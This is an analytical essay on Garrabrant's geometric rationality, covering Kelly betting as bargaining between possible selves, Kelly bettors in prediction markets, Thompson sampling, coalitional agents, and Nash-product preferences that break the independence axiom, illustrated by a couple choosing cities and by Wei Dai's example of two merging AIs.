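The best stake is $17.89. The heads-self still gets $117, but the tails-self now gets $82.11. Since the product is the geometric expectation of Helen's wealth, the bargain gives the Kelly stake at any odds.

### Three bettors and Bayes' rule

Garrabrant's main example adds two more people, here called Tom and Marge. Tom has $100 and thinks the coin has a 90 per cent chance of landing tails. Marge has $200 and no opinion of her own about the coin, but she thinks Helen and Tom are equally likely to be right. Her chance of tails is therefore the average of 40 and 90 per cent, or 65 per cent. All three bet at even odds, the coin lands heads, and they bet again:

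| | Helen | Tom | Helen and Tom combined | Marge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | $100 | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| Believed chance of heads | 60% | 10% | | 35% |
| First stake | $20 on heads | $80 on tails | $60 on tails | $60 on tails |
| Wealth after heads | $120 | $20 | $140 | $140 |
| New chance of heads | 60% | 10% | | 52.9% |
| Second stake | $24 on heads | $16 on tails | $8 on heads | $8 on heads |

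Marge's first stake equals the net stake of the other two. At even odds, someone with wealth w who gives heads probability p stakes w(2p − 1) on heads, where a negative stake is a bet on tails. The sum of these stakes equals the stake of one person who has everyone's money and whose belief is the wealth-weighted average of theirs.

Helen and Tom's combined bet no longer matches Marge's if everyone puts all their money on the side they think is more likely. Helen then bets $100 on heads and Tom bets $100 on tails, so their bets cancel out, while Marge bets $200 on tails. Garrabrant compares this to majority voting, where the result depends on how one draws the districts. Kelly betting is more like proportional representation, where the district boundaries don't affect the result.

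The second round matches because the first round divided the money between Helen and Tom in the same ratio as Bayes' rule divides Marge's belief between them. Marge started with even odds on Helen or Tom being right. Helen gave heads a probability of 0.6 and Tom gave it 0.1, so after seeing heads Marge should favour Helen by 6 to 1. Helen now has $120 and Tom has $20, which is the same ratio. Marge's new probability of heads is 6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 37/70, which leads to a bet of $8 on heads. Garrabrant accordingly lists Bayesian updating as "arguably" one of the techniques of geometric rationality.

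The same result holds when Kelly bettors trade with each other instead of with a bookmaker who offers even odds, as Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*. The price of a ticket that pays $1 on heads settles at the average of the bettors' probabilities of heads, weighted by wealth. If the coin lands heads, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by pᵢ/pₘ, where pᵢ is her probability of heads and pₘ is the price. This is Bayes' rule, with shares of wealth as the prior probabilities. If Helen and Tom trade only with each other, the price is 35 cents, and after heads they have about $171 and $29, which is again a ratio of 6 to 1.

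Beygelzimer and colleagues also compared the market's forecasts with those of its best member. They scored each forecaster by adding up −ln of the probability she gave to whatever happened, so lower scores are better. The market's score exceeds any bettor's by at most ln(1/w), where w is her initial share of the wealth. For one of 100 equally rich bettors, the gap is at most about 4.6, however many bets they make. This bound holds because her final share is w multiplied by e raised to the power of the gap, and that share cannot exceed 1. In a simulation, the price closely followed the observed frequency of heads even though the 100 bettors' randomly chosen beliefs never changed.

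These results show that a population of Kelly bettors pools its members' beliefs well, but they are a weaker reason for Helen herself to bet this way. She may be glad that the market's forecasts improve when Tom loses his money, but Tom might have wanted to risk less of it.

### Half-Kelly betting as deference

Garrabrant interprets half-Kelly betting as partial deference to the market. If Helen's probability is 60 per cent, the market price implies 50 per cent, and she gives the two equal weight, she should bet as if the probability were 55 per cent. The Kelly stake is then 10 per cent of her wealth, half what she would stake on her own view alone. She is like two bettors with $50 each, one of whom bets on Helen's view while the other trusts the price and bets nothing.

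Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that, for any fraction λ and any price, staking λ times the Kelly amount is the same as making a full Kelly bet with the belief λp + (1 − λ)pₘ. If Helen has watched t flips and thinks the market price reflects t′ flips, then under standard assumptions λ should be t/(t + t′). Half-Kelly betting therefore suits someone who thinks the market price reflects as much evidence as she has.

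The equivalence holds for one bet at a time. If the coin lands heads, the bettor who trusts Helen's view has $60 and the one who trusts the market has $50. By Bayes' rule, Helen should now trust herself a little more and stake 10.9 per cent. If she keeps betting half-Kelly, she stakes 10 per cent again, as if she had moved $5 from the winner to the other bettor. Garrabrant thinks this subsidy is reasonable for someone who doubts her ability to update correctly.

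Betting half stakes also undoes the match between Marge and the other two. If all three do it, Marge's first bet still equals Helen and Tom's net bet of $30 on tails. But after heads, Helen has $110 and Tom has $60, far from the 6 to 1 odds that Marge reaches by Bayes' rule. Helen and Tom now bet a net $13 on tails, while Marge bets about $5 on heads. When Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated bettors who staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the market price stayed volatile and depended more on recent flips than on old ones.

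### Thompson sampling

Someone who has to act repeatedly can also share out the choice of action. Suppose a player chooses each day between two slot machines. Machine A pays £1 half the time. Machine B pays £1 either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the higher rate is the true one. B's expected payout is 38p and A's is 50p, so a player who maximizes each day's expected reward always chooses A and never finds out how often B pays.

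William Thompson's method, now called Thompson sampling, works as follows:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, with the chance of each equal to its current probability.
2. Take the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Observe the result and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat.

On the first day, the player has a 30 per cent chance of trying B. If B pays, the probability that it is generous rises to 63 per cent, and so does her chance of choosing it the next day. If it doesn't pay, both fall to about 10 per cent. In general, her chance of taking each action equals the probability that it is the best one.

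*Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (Garrabrant, 2022) derives this behaviour from a geometric expectation. Let vₐ be the probability that action a is best, and pₐ the probability with which the player takes it. She chooses the pₐ to maximize the product of pₐ^vₐ over all actions, which is the geometric expectation, across hypotheses, of her chance of taking the action that is best under each one. The solution is pₐ = vₐ. If each ratio pₐ/vₐ is given probability vₐ, the ordinary expectation of the ratios is at most 1, because the pₐ add up to 1. Their geometric expectation therefore cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if every pₐ equals vₐ. If she maximized the ordinary expectation of her chances instead, she would always take the action with the largest vₐ, which Garrabrant calls plurality.

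The method is useful when, for example, an agent considers the hypothesis that wolves will eat her if she takes a certain path. If she maximizes expected reward and finds the hypothesis probable enough, she never takes the path, so she never gets any evidence against it. She could explore at random on a fixed share of days, but then she would keep making random mistakes forever. If she explores less and less often, she may miss the days that matter. For example, if the hypothesis says that the wolves come only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and she explores on day n with probability 1/n, there is a 29 per cent chance that she explores on none of those days.

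Thompson sampling explores only when exploring is the best action under some hypothesis with non-negligible probability. Garrabrant sketches an argument that the chance of taking the best action approaches 1 if the true hypothesis starts with positive probability and that action is better than the rest by some minimum margin. The method also limits the influence of tiny chances of enormous rewards, because a one-in-a-million hypothesis determines the action only one time in a million, however large the reward it predicts.

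Ignoring the stakes is also a weakness of Thompson sampling. If the agent assigns a probability of one half to the wolves being real, and they are, it has a one-half chance of going to them on the first day. Thompson sampling's guarantees apply to agents who survive their mistakes and learn from them.

A reader of the post described another failure. A suitcase has a six-digit lock. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess earns 1, and passing earns 9. Passing is clearly sensible, but under each hypothesis about the combination, the best action is to guess that combination. A Thompson sampler therefore never passes and makes about 500,000 guesses before she finds the right one. Garrabrant's plurality rule does the same, so the geometric expectation is not the cause. Both rules fail because they consider only which action is best under each hypothesis and ignore how good the other actions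 are. If a single hypothesis covers all million combinations and treats the right one as a matter of chance, both rules lead to passing.

The choice of boundaries therefore makes a great difference. Garrabrant uses ordinary expectations inside each hypothesis and a geometric expectation across hypotheses. He thinks a single extreme possibility can take over when everything is inside one boundary. Drawing boundaries too finely leads to worse guesses. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and guesses heads 60 per cent of the time, is right on 52 per cent of flips, instead of the 60 per cent they would get by always guessing heads. He offers no general rule for where the boundary should go. Readers of the post suggested using ordinary averages wherever the things inside share a common currency.

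Describing Thompson sampling in terms of shares also doesn't explain why it performs so well. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi wrote in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) that exactly how the random draw balances exploration and exploitation was still a mystery, even though the method is among the most widely used and studied of its kind.

### Conflicting desires

Garrabrant applies the same approach to a person who is two-thirds devoted to saving the world and one-third devoted to video games. The person first agrees with herself to work two thirds of the time. Then she notices that she would have more influence in some circumstances than in others, and wonders whether to work only when she has more influence.

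His model has five equally likely kinds of world, numbered 1 to 5, and an hour of work in world i achieves i units of good. If pᵢ is the share of time she works in world i, her altruistic desire has utility p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅ and a weight of 2/3. If her desire to play is a single desire for total playing time across all the worlds, then under the Nash bargain she works all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and plays all the time in worlds 1 and 2.

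Garrabrant thinks this misdescribes the desire to play. In world 5 she wants to play there, and it is no comfort that she would have played all day in world 1. He therefore splits the desire into five, one for each world, with a weight of 1/15 and a utility of 1 − pᵢ each. The solution becomes pᵢ = (i − 1)/i:

| World | Good done per hour | Work with one desire to play | Work with five local desires |
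|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 80% |

With the local desires, she works 54 per cent of the time on average. She does 10 units of good in total across the five worlds, the same as if she worked two thirds of the time in every world. She gains this extra leisure because good counts equally towards her altruism whichever world it happens in, so she can work less in the worlds where an hour of work achieves little. In every world she keeps at least a fifth of her time for play.

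Garrabrant also discusses reasons to give up sharing and simply maximize. One is that long-run growth and exploration are no longer useful when few rounds are left. He replies that the fairness argument for Kelly betting applies even to a single round. Another is that a low chance of success favours long shots. He answers that people who think their chances are low may be wrong, in which case reckless gambles would do damage.

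A third reason is that one person's contribution may be small. Suppose a cause has 100,000 supporters with £100 each, and one of them can bet at even odds on a coin that she knows lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The Kelly stake for the cause's £10 million is £2 million, so she should bet all £100. But if every supporter reasons like this about the same coin, the cause has a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. Garrabrant points out that it is a mistake for her to treat everyone else's money as fixed when they make the same decision for the same reasons. The reasoning is sound if each supporter bets on a separate coin.

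### Agents as coalitions

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has tried to turn this picture into a general theory of agents. *Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) treats an agent's goals as subagents that protect their own interests and bargain as the agent learns. His example is a medieval believer who wants above all for his soul to reach heaven, but later concludes that souls don't exist. He could drop the goal, or keep it unchanged and act on increasingly convoluted ideas of what would follow if God existed. A coalition can instead compromise by adapting the goal, perhaps into avoiding torture in this life.

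Ngo credits Garrabrant with persuasive arguments that the outcome of a bargain need not satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. He also notes that his childhood goals still influence what he does. He thinks an ideal agent would respect its earlier selves too, just as the United States still balances the rights of the states that formed it against central power. He calls the idea speculative and says its main difficulty is that nothing forces a later self to keep an earlier self's promises. He tentatively answers that someone who breaks those promises has no reason to expect her future selves to keep hers.

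In 2025 Ngo put more weight on honesty. If a group maximizes a weighted sum of the utilities its members report, each member gains by exaggerating. He prefers procedures in which honesty is each person's best strategy, such as having one person cut a cake and another choose. He suggests that an agent might combine its subagents' beliefs through prediction markets, choose plans by auction and settle values by vote. A critic objected that any efficient merger of two agents maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo replied that members who can't trust each other may accept some inefficiency to keep their power, as democracies do. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on members mistrusting each other and doesn't require a group to multiply utilities.

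*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents each subagent by a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, and measures how well the subagent does in an outcome by the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome. The paper uses the logarithm because training rewards language models for giving high log-probability to real text. To combine subagents with weights βᵢ, it multiplies the terms Pᵢ^βᵢ for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1.

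Take two desires about how to spend an evening, with equal weights:

| | Stay home | Cinema | Opera | First desire's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First desire | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
| Second desire | 90% | 2% | 8% | |
| Ordinary average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |
| Geometric combination | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |

The first desire does better under the geometric combination than under its own distribution, and by symmetry so does the second. Lee and colleagues proved that all members can gain this way only if there are at least three outcomes. They also proved that the ordinary average, which is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen member decide, can never make all members better off. Even with geometric combination, for some groups no weights make every member better off.

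These gains may not come from cooperation. If the person always stayed at home, the first desire would score −0.105, better than anything in the table. The score rises when probability is concentrated on outcomes that a subagent already considers likely, and multiplying the distributions does this somewhat.

### Whether a merely possible self has a claim

Bill and Jack both exist, and either can refuse a barter, but only one of Helen's two selves will ever exist. If the coin lands heads, there is no tails-self she has taken money from, and it is hard to see why someone who never exists should own 40 per cent of her money.

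Defenders of expected utility can add that Helen already takes the tails-self into account by giving tails a weight of 0.4. If her utility is logarithmic, she will stake the same $20 without thinking about ownership. So Kelly betting alone doesn't show that a person recognizes the claims of possible selves.

The two accounts differ once Helen allows for the diminishing value of money. Suppose her utility is the logarithm of her wealth plus one dollar. Maximizing expected utility then gives a stake of $20.20, while a Nash bargain between selves with this utility function gives about $16.70, because it applies a second logarithm. Garrabrant calls this not entirely crazy but does not endorse it. The smaller stake lowers Helen's expected utility, which only the claims of the selves could justify.

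Garrabrant argues that the lack of compensation supports his view. Maximizing expected wealth would be fine if the lucky self could send money to the unlucky ones, but she can't, so nearly all of them end up broke after many bets. This resembles the argument for using the Nash product when side payments are impossible. But it assumes that possible selves are separate parties, like Bill and Jack, which is the point in dispute. Before the toss, Helen can accept a risk on behalf of everyone she might become, because they are all her.

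He also imagines his desire to play as a self that doesn't yet know which world it is in, and reports that this self would rather have some play in every world than more play in a few. Many people would share this preference. An expected utility maximizer can have it too if each extra hour of play matters less to her than the last, so the preference is not evidence that the selves have separate claims.

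Even if the selves do have claims, it is unclear what they would agree on. Garrabrant measures their gains from having no money at all. In the bet that pays 95 cents per dollar, other zero points lead to other stakes:

| What the selves get if they fail to agree | Stake on heads |
|---|---|
| No money | $17.89 |
| The results of betting their shares separately, $117 or $78 | $20.36 |
| No bet, so $100 either way | $0 |

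If people cannot agree on a bet, they usually don't make it. If bargaining started from making no bet, the tails-self would veto every bet on heads, however good the odds. The argument gives Kelly's stake only because of its choice of zero, and at the end of his series Garrabrant lists the origin of the zero points among the flaws he had played down. The zero is easier to justify for Thompson sampling, because each hypothesis's gain is a probability, which has a natural zero. But this doesn't explain why the gain should be influence over the action in Thompson sampling and money in Kelly betting.

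Boundaries can also change the outcome of a bargain. Suppose two pairs of people are choosing between X and Y. Under X, the product of the members' gains is 5 for the first pair and 12 for the second. Under Y, the products are 7 and 8. If all four people bargain directly, X wins by 60 to 56. Now suppose each pair bargains as a unit, and without a deal the first pair could reach a product of 4 and the second a product of 2. Subtracting these fallbacks leaves gains of 1 and 10 under X and 3 and 6 under Y, so Y wins by 18 to 10. The two methods are only sure to agree if both fallback products are zero.

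The objection that possible selves don't exist is much weaker against sharing a decision among desires. The desire to work and the desire to play both exist in the same person, and a plan that ignores either can fail as a result. Sharing among hypotheses can be justified even if they have no claim to a share, since an agent can use Thompson sampling simply because it helps her learn.

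## Geometrically rational preferences and the independence axiom

Kelly betting satisfies the independence axiom, but Garrabrant rejects the axiom because of decisions that involve several utility functions, such as Nash bargains. He defines "geometrically rational" narrowly to make the claim precise.

### The definition

A ranking of lotteries is geometrically rational in this sense if there is a probability distribution P over utility functions, each with values between 0 and 1, such that for any lotteries L and M

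L ≼ M if and only if G_U[E_L[U]] ≤ G_U[E_M[U]].

Here E_L[U] is the expected utility of the lottery L under the utility function U, and G_U is the geometric expectation across the utility functions, weighted by P. So one first calculates the lottery's expected utility under each function, then takes the weighted geometric mean of the results. For two equally weighted functions, the score is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities, which ranks lotteries in the same order as the product.

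If P gives probability 1 to a single function, the geometric expectation has only one number to average, and the rule reduces to expected utility maximization. Any expected utility maximizer whose utilities are bounded is therefore geometrically rational, since she can rescale them to fit between 0 and 1. The rule also reduces to expected utility maximization if P is spread over several functions that rank all lotteries the same way, because whatever raises one expected utility raises them all.

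### Alice, Bob and three cities

Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to buy a house and spend the rest of their lives. He treats the couple as one agent. He gives no numbers, but these equally weighted utilities fit his story:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |

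If they can choose only between Atlanta and Boston, they choose Boston. Now suppose Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which they would accept. They have to decide where to go if the offer doesn't come:

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.426 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

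The couple choose Atlanta as the fallback, which violates the independence axiom. Both plans contain the same 80 per cent chance of California, so the axiom requires the couple to rank the plans in the same order as the two cities, but they rank the plans in the opposite order.

The reversal happens because the product of the two utilities depends on the proportional change in each. Without the job, choosing Boston over Atlanta makes Bob's utility five times as large and divides Alice's by 2.5. When the job is possible, the same switch raises Bob's expected utility by only 10 per cent and lowers Alice's by 23 per cent, because Bob already expects to get most of what he wants. The fallback therefore becomes Atlanta, which Alice prefers. With these utilities, it changes once the chance of California exceeds about 18.5 per cent.

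*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a later reconstruction of Garrabrant's ideas, calls this wisdom, because the couple share the benefit of Bob's prospects. It also suggests that discovering a new option can reverse an agent's preferences between old ones. But if the utilities and zero points stay fixed, a city that the couple could choose but don't has no effect on how they rank the others. Their ranking changes only with their chance of ending up in California.

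### Preferring a lottery to both of its prizes

The couple may also want to leave the decision to chance. Suppose there is no job, and they go to Atlanta with probability p and to Boston otherwise. Alice's expected utility is 0.4 + 0.6p and Bob's is 0.5 − 0.4p, so the product is

0.2 + 0.14p − 0.24p².

This is highest, at 0.220, when p is about 0.29. The lottery then beats both Boston, at 0.20, and Atlanta, at 0.10, which is a preference no expected utility maximizer can have.

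*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains that multiplying two averages produces terms that combine one person's utility from one outcome with the other person's utility from another. The couple's product can be written as 0.1p² + 0.2(1−p)² + 0.54p(1−p). Most of the 0.54 comes from multiplying Alice's utility in Atlanta by Bob's utility in Boston. A critic can object that this counts a combination that cannot occur, since the couple will never live in both cities. Garrabrant has to reply that the product measures how fairly the couple treat each other's prospects, and that before the draw each of them has a chance of their favourite city.

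Anyone who prefers a lottery to each of its prizes violates stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it offers at least as high a chance of something at least that good, and for some outcome a higher chance. The couple ranks Boston above Atlanta, so going to Boston for certain dominates a lottery with a 29 per cent chance of Atlanta, yet they prefer the lottery.

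California is the couple's best city, with a product of 0.40, but they would rather have an 80 per cent chance of California and a 20 per cent chance of Atlanta, their worst city, than California for certain. If Bob already had a firm offer, they would be glad to hear that it had become slightly uncertain. Garrabrant assumes that they will move to California if they can. With these utilities, however, the best lottery over the two cities has a 22 per cent chance of Atlanta, so even if the 80 per cent chance produced an offer, they would ideally turn it down about 3 per cent of the time.

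Rank-dependent utility also drops independence, but it doesn't go this far. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) points out that rank-dependent theories satisfy a related condition, State Dominance, which says that one option is at least as good as another overall if its outcome is at least as good however the world turns out. A couple following Quiggin's or Buchak's theory could not rank the lottery above Boston. Garrabrant's rule also breaks betweenness, a weakened form of independence described in *On The Independence Axiom*. Betweenness requires a mixture of two equally good lotteries to be as good as each of them.

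Dominance is very hard to give up when one person with one interest is choosing, because she would be choosing to risk getting something she likes less. It is less compelling for the couple, because Atlanta is worse in their joint ranking of cities but not for Alice, and that ranking doesn't reflect who gets their way.

### The order of the averages

The couple break independence only because they first take an ordinary average over outcomes and then a geometric average over people. The table below compares this with three other ways to average their utilities. Wherever the average over people is geometric, the table shows square roots of products, so the last row gives the square roots of the products above.

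| Rule | Atlanta | Boston | 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 80% California, otherwise Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average over both people and outcomes | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Geometric average over both | 0.316 | 0.447 | 0.551 | 0.590 |
| Geometric over people in each city, then ordinary over outcomes | 0.316 | 0.447 | 0.569 | 0.595 |
| Ordinary over outcomes for each person, then geometric over people (Garrabrant) | 0.316 | 0.447 | 0.653 | 0.600 |

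Only Garrabrant's rule reverses the ranking. Each of the others is equivalent to giving every city a single number and taking its expectation, which guarantees independence. For example, if the couple multiply their utilities within each city first, California is worth 0.632 to them whatever the other possible outcomes are.

In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) describe a case where the order determines who gets money. Two people need the same indivisible unit of health, and there are also two units of money to distribute. Health is worth 10 to either of them, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. If they toss a coin for the health, they could each take one unit of money or give both units to the loser.

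If the couple split the money equally, each has an expected utility of ½(12 + 2) = 7, and the product is 49. If the loser takes all the money, each expects ½(10 + 3) = 6.5, and the product is 42.25. Garrabrant's method, which takes expectations before multiplying, therefore favours the equal split. Multiplying utilities within each outcome instead favours giving the loser all the money, which scores 10 × 3 = 30, against 12 × 2 = 24 for the equal split. Garrabrant's method favours equal prospects, whereas the second favours equality in what people end up with. A reader of Garrabrant's post preferred the second method and suggested that the couple put more of their resources into whichever spouse has worse luck, which he thought should restore independence.

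Another reader proposed a jigsaw as a natural example of geometric rationality. Two subagents each look for one piece, and the puzzle is worth something only if they find both, so one should multiply their chances. But the example supports multiplying the chances before averaging over a coin toss, not after. Suppose the first piece has a 90 per cent chance of being found in the kitchen and 10 per cent in the attic, and the second has the reverse chances. If the two searches are independent, each room offers a 9 per cent chance of completing the puzzle, and so does tossing a coin to choose the room. Garrabrant's rule averages each subagent's chances first, so it would give the coin toss a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and treat it as a great improvement. Multiplying after averaging makes sense only if the parties have separate claims to be satisfied, not merely because they contribute to a joint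 result.

### An indivisible good

The best-known argument for letting a group prefer lotteries predates Garrabrant's. Diamond (1967) raised it against Harsanyi's derivation of utilitarianism in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. In Epstein and Segal's account of the case, a government has one unit of an indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If giving it to the second citizen would be just as good as giving it to the first, independence implies that the coin toss is also just as good. Many people think the coin toss is better, because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

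Garrabrant's rule also favors the coin toss. If someone who gets the good has utility a and someone who doesn't has utility b, giving it away outright scores √(ab), while tossing a coin scores (a + b)/2. The geometric expectation is lower than the ordinary one whenever a and b differ, so the toss scores higher. The choice of zero is still a problem, because if b is zero, giving the good to one citizen outright scores zero, the same as throwing it away.

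Bradley and Stefánsson ask which theories can support the coin toss in general. They assume a social planner follows ex ante Pareto and people share the same attitude to risk. The planner then prefers the toss exactly when she is more averse to inequality between people than they are to risk. For example, if Ann and Bob each value a half chance of $100 at $50, and the planner thinks that one of them having $100 is only as good as both having $40, she should toss a coin. A planner who only adds up their interests has no reason to toss it. If Ann and Bob dislike risk so much that a half chance of a kidney is worth only a quarter of a kidney to each, she has a reason to avoid the lottery, since it produces half as much total good as giving the kidney to one of them outright.

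Lotteries may be useful for other reasons. In the 1840s a seaman named Holmes was tried for helping to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge said that the victims should have been chosen by lot. He thought this was the fairest method and the only protection against partiality. Using a lottery to protect against partiality is compatible with independence, because someone who expects officials to be corrupt can prefer a lottery for its results.

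Harsanyi replied that chance already plays a large part in people's lives through their genes and upbringing, so the government doesn't need to add its own lotteries. Epstein and Segal answer that another lottery improves matters only if the options are still equally good. If nature has already given both people a fair chance and one has won, society may have reason to respect the result. But their theory has no rule for when to start counting past chances. The same problem arises for Alice and Bob, because if Bob's 80 per cent chance of California counts in Alice's favour, it is unclear whether his lucky choice of career ten years ago should count too.

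### Two AIs that want to merge

Wei Dai reached a similar conclusion about artificial agents in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a post to the SL4 mailing list. In his example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another into staples. Each has a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They cannot both succeed, and they could both fail by fighting a destructive war or dividing the universe equally.

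Dai had earlier suggested that two AIs could merge into a new one that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights, the new AI would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. If one AI values paperclips and the other staples, and both know that paperclips are certain to succeed while staples have a 98 per cent chance, the staple AI will expect to get nothing and refuse to merge. It would agree to a merger that gave it close to an even chance. But no expected utility maximizer can strictly prefer an even chance of paperclips or staples to each option on its own. Dai concluded that AIs might voluntarily merge into an agent that breaks the standard axioms, and that we need a broader definition of rationality.

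Under Garrabrant's rule, the merged agent pursues paperclips with the probability p that maximizes p × 0.98(1 − p), so p is one half. The factor of 0.98 doesn't affect the choice, because it multiplies the product equally for every p. A reader of Dai's example asked why the two goals should have equal chances if one AI is stronger, but the chances need not be equal. Suppose the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and the staple AI a 20 per cent chance, and whichever goal the merged agent chooses is certain to succeed. If each AI's gain is measured relative to its chance of winning the war, the product is (p − 0.6)(0.8 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7.

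Another response is that the two AIs could toss a coin they both trust, then build an ordinary expected utility maximizer with the winner's goal. This works, and the AI they build need not violate any axiom. However, the two AIs together still prefer the toss to either result. Dai's example is therefore strong evidence that agreements between agents can violate independence, but weaker evidence that the agents they create will.

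### Describing the outcomes more finely

A defender of expected utility can say that the three city names leave out something the couple care about. One reader of Garrabrant's post proposed adding the job offer to the description. The couple could then have a single utility function that treats Atlanta after an offer and Atlanta without one as different outcomes. The reader found it odd for an agent's preferences about events to depend on its own probabilities, and thought this removed the appeal of geometric rationality.

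The description has to include how likely the job offer was, not just whether Bob got it. The couple end up without an offer both when the job never existed and when Bob had an 80 per cent chance of it, but they prefer Boston in the first case and Atlanta in the second. Adding that Bob applied for a job wouldn't be enough, because they would still choose Boston if his chance had been 10 per cent.

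Broome similarly includes fairness in the outcome in Diamond's case. "Ann gets the kidney by a fair procedure" is then better than "Ann gets the kidney because an official picked her", and independence no longer requires the lottery to be exactly as good as giving her the kidney outright. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but say that it doesn't settle how to redescribe outcomes, or whether this can be done without contradiction. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes that the agent can compare all lotteries over the outcomes. If one outcome is "Ann gets the kidney after a fair coin toss", the agent must also rank a lottery that gives this outcome for certain, and it is hard to make sense of a fair coin toss that Ann was certain to win.

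Bradley and Stefánsson develop their own version, chance-sensitive utility, in which having a chance of a good is itself good for a person. If each additional bit of chance is worth less than the last, two people with half a chance each have more good between them than one person with a certainty, so even a planner who only adds up people's good prefers the lottery. They support this assumption by arguing that it can explain evidence that people dislike gambles with unknown probabilities. But their theory implies that a planner who maximizes total good should sometimes give a larger chance to whoever benefits more from taking risks. They accept this, though it undermines the idea that a fair lottery gives equal chances to people with equal claims.

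Redescription can probably reproduce any choice the couple make, but it has to treat Atlanta as a different outcome for every chance of California, each with its own utility. Garrabrant's rule needs only the six utilities in the first table and the two weights. He agrees that the couple care about what would have happened elsewhere, and calls their preference for fairness non-local, but he puts that concern into the rule for combining utilities instead of the description of the cities.

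### Compensating the loser

A second objection is that a couple who can compensate each other don't need to take turns. Bob could promise Alice that he will more than make up for her loss if the job falls through and they move to Boston. If this promise leaves both of them better off than going to Atlanta, insisting on Atlanta is wasteful.

Garrabrant agrees that if Alice and Bob can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximize the total at that rate and then compensate whoever loses out. At a one-for-one rate, Atlanta has a total of 1.1 and Boston 0.9, so they should go to Atlanta and Alice should compensate Bob. If every unit Bob gives up brings Alice more than 1.5 units, Boston has the larger total and Bob should compensate her. In both cases, the best fallback doesn't depend on the chance of California, so their choices satisfy independence.

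He used the example of deciding where to spend one's life because efficient compensation for it seems impossible. This is reasonable, though couples can usually compensate each other a little, perhaps with long visits or by letting the partner who loses choose the house. The case for violating independence applies only to the part of the disagreement that such compensation cannot settle.

### Whether a couple has preferences

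Some readers accepted the couple's choice but denied that it expressed a preference. They thought Alice and Bob were following a collective decision rule, which may be good for practical reasons, such as keeping people honest or making decisions easier. One argued that calling the rule a form of rationality confuses people and encourages them to reject the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms for individuals. He would rather call it Nash bargaining, and he cited Harsanyi's theorem as proof that only a weighted sum should be called a group's preferences.

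Harsanyi's theorem cannot settle this, because it assumes that the group's ranking obeys independence. Anyone who raises the objection about names also accepts that the couple may follow a rule that breaks independence, which means the axiom is not a requirement on every sensible way of ranking options. It might still apply to individuals, but Garrabrant asks why Bob should be capable of having preferences if the couple is not. He thinks a person can reasonably treat her different kinds of preferences the way Alice and Bob treat each other.

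That claim is weaker than the one about couples, because Alice can complain or leave if Bob always gets his way. A person's desire for leisure can't, although ignoring it may make her plans fail. Someone who thinks her desires matter only for how well her life goes as a whole has no reason to be fair between them, so she can obey independence without neglecting anything she cares about.

The couple can randomize where they will live by agreeing to follow a coin toss. Another reader thought nobody could randomize her own actions, because once she has all the information behind a decision, she knows what she will do. This objection misunderstands what a lottery requires, since neither member of the couple knows where they will live until they see the coin.

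### Weaker axioms and Garrabrant's doubts

Garrabrant doesn't think his definition is good enough, and he restricts it to the post where he gives it. He agreed with a reader that it describes Nash bargaining better than Kelly betting. He told another reader that the series collected related ideas without giving them much theoretical grounding. He had delayed publication to develop that grounding, but gave up and posted what he had when people wanted guidance after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

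The couple's reversal also depends on the zero points. Adding 1 to all six utilities gives Atlanta a product of 2.2 and Boston 2.1, so the couple choose Atlanta with or without the prospect of California. They still prefer a lottery between the two cities to either one, but now with a 71 per cent chance of Atlanta.

In *Concave Utility Question* (2023), Garrabrant looked for axioms to replace independence. He kept completeness, transitivity and continuity, and added two weaker conditions:

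- If A is at least as good as B, then any mixture of A and B is at least as good as B.
- If some mixture that includes a chance of A is no better than B, where the rest of the mixture is B, then A is no better than B either.

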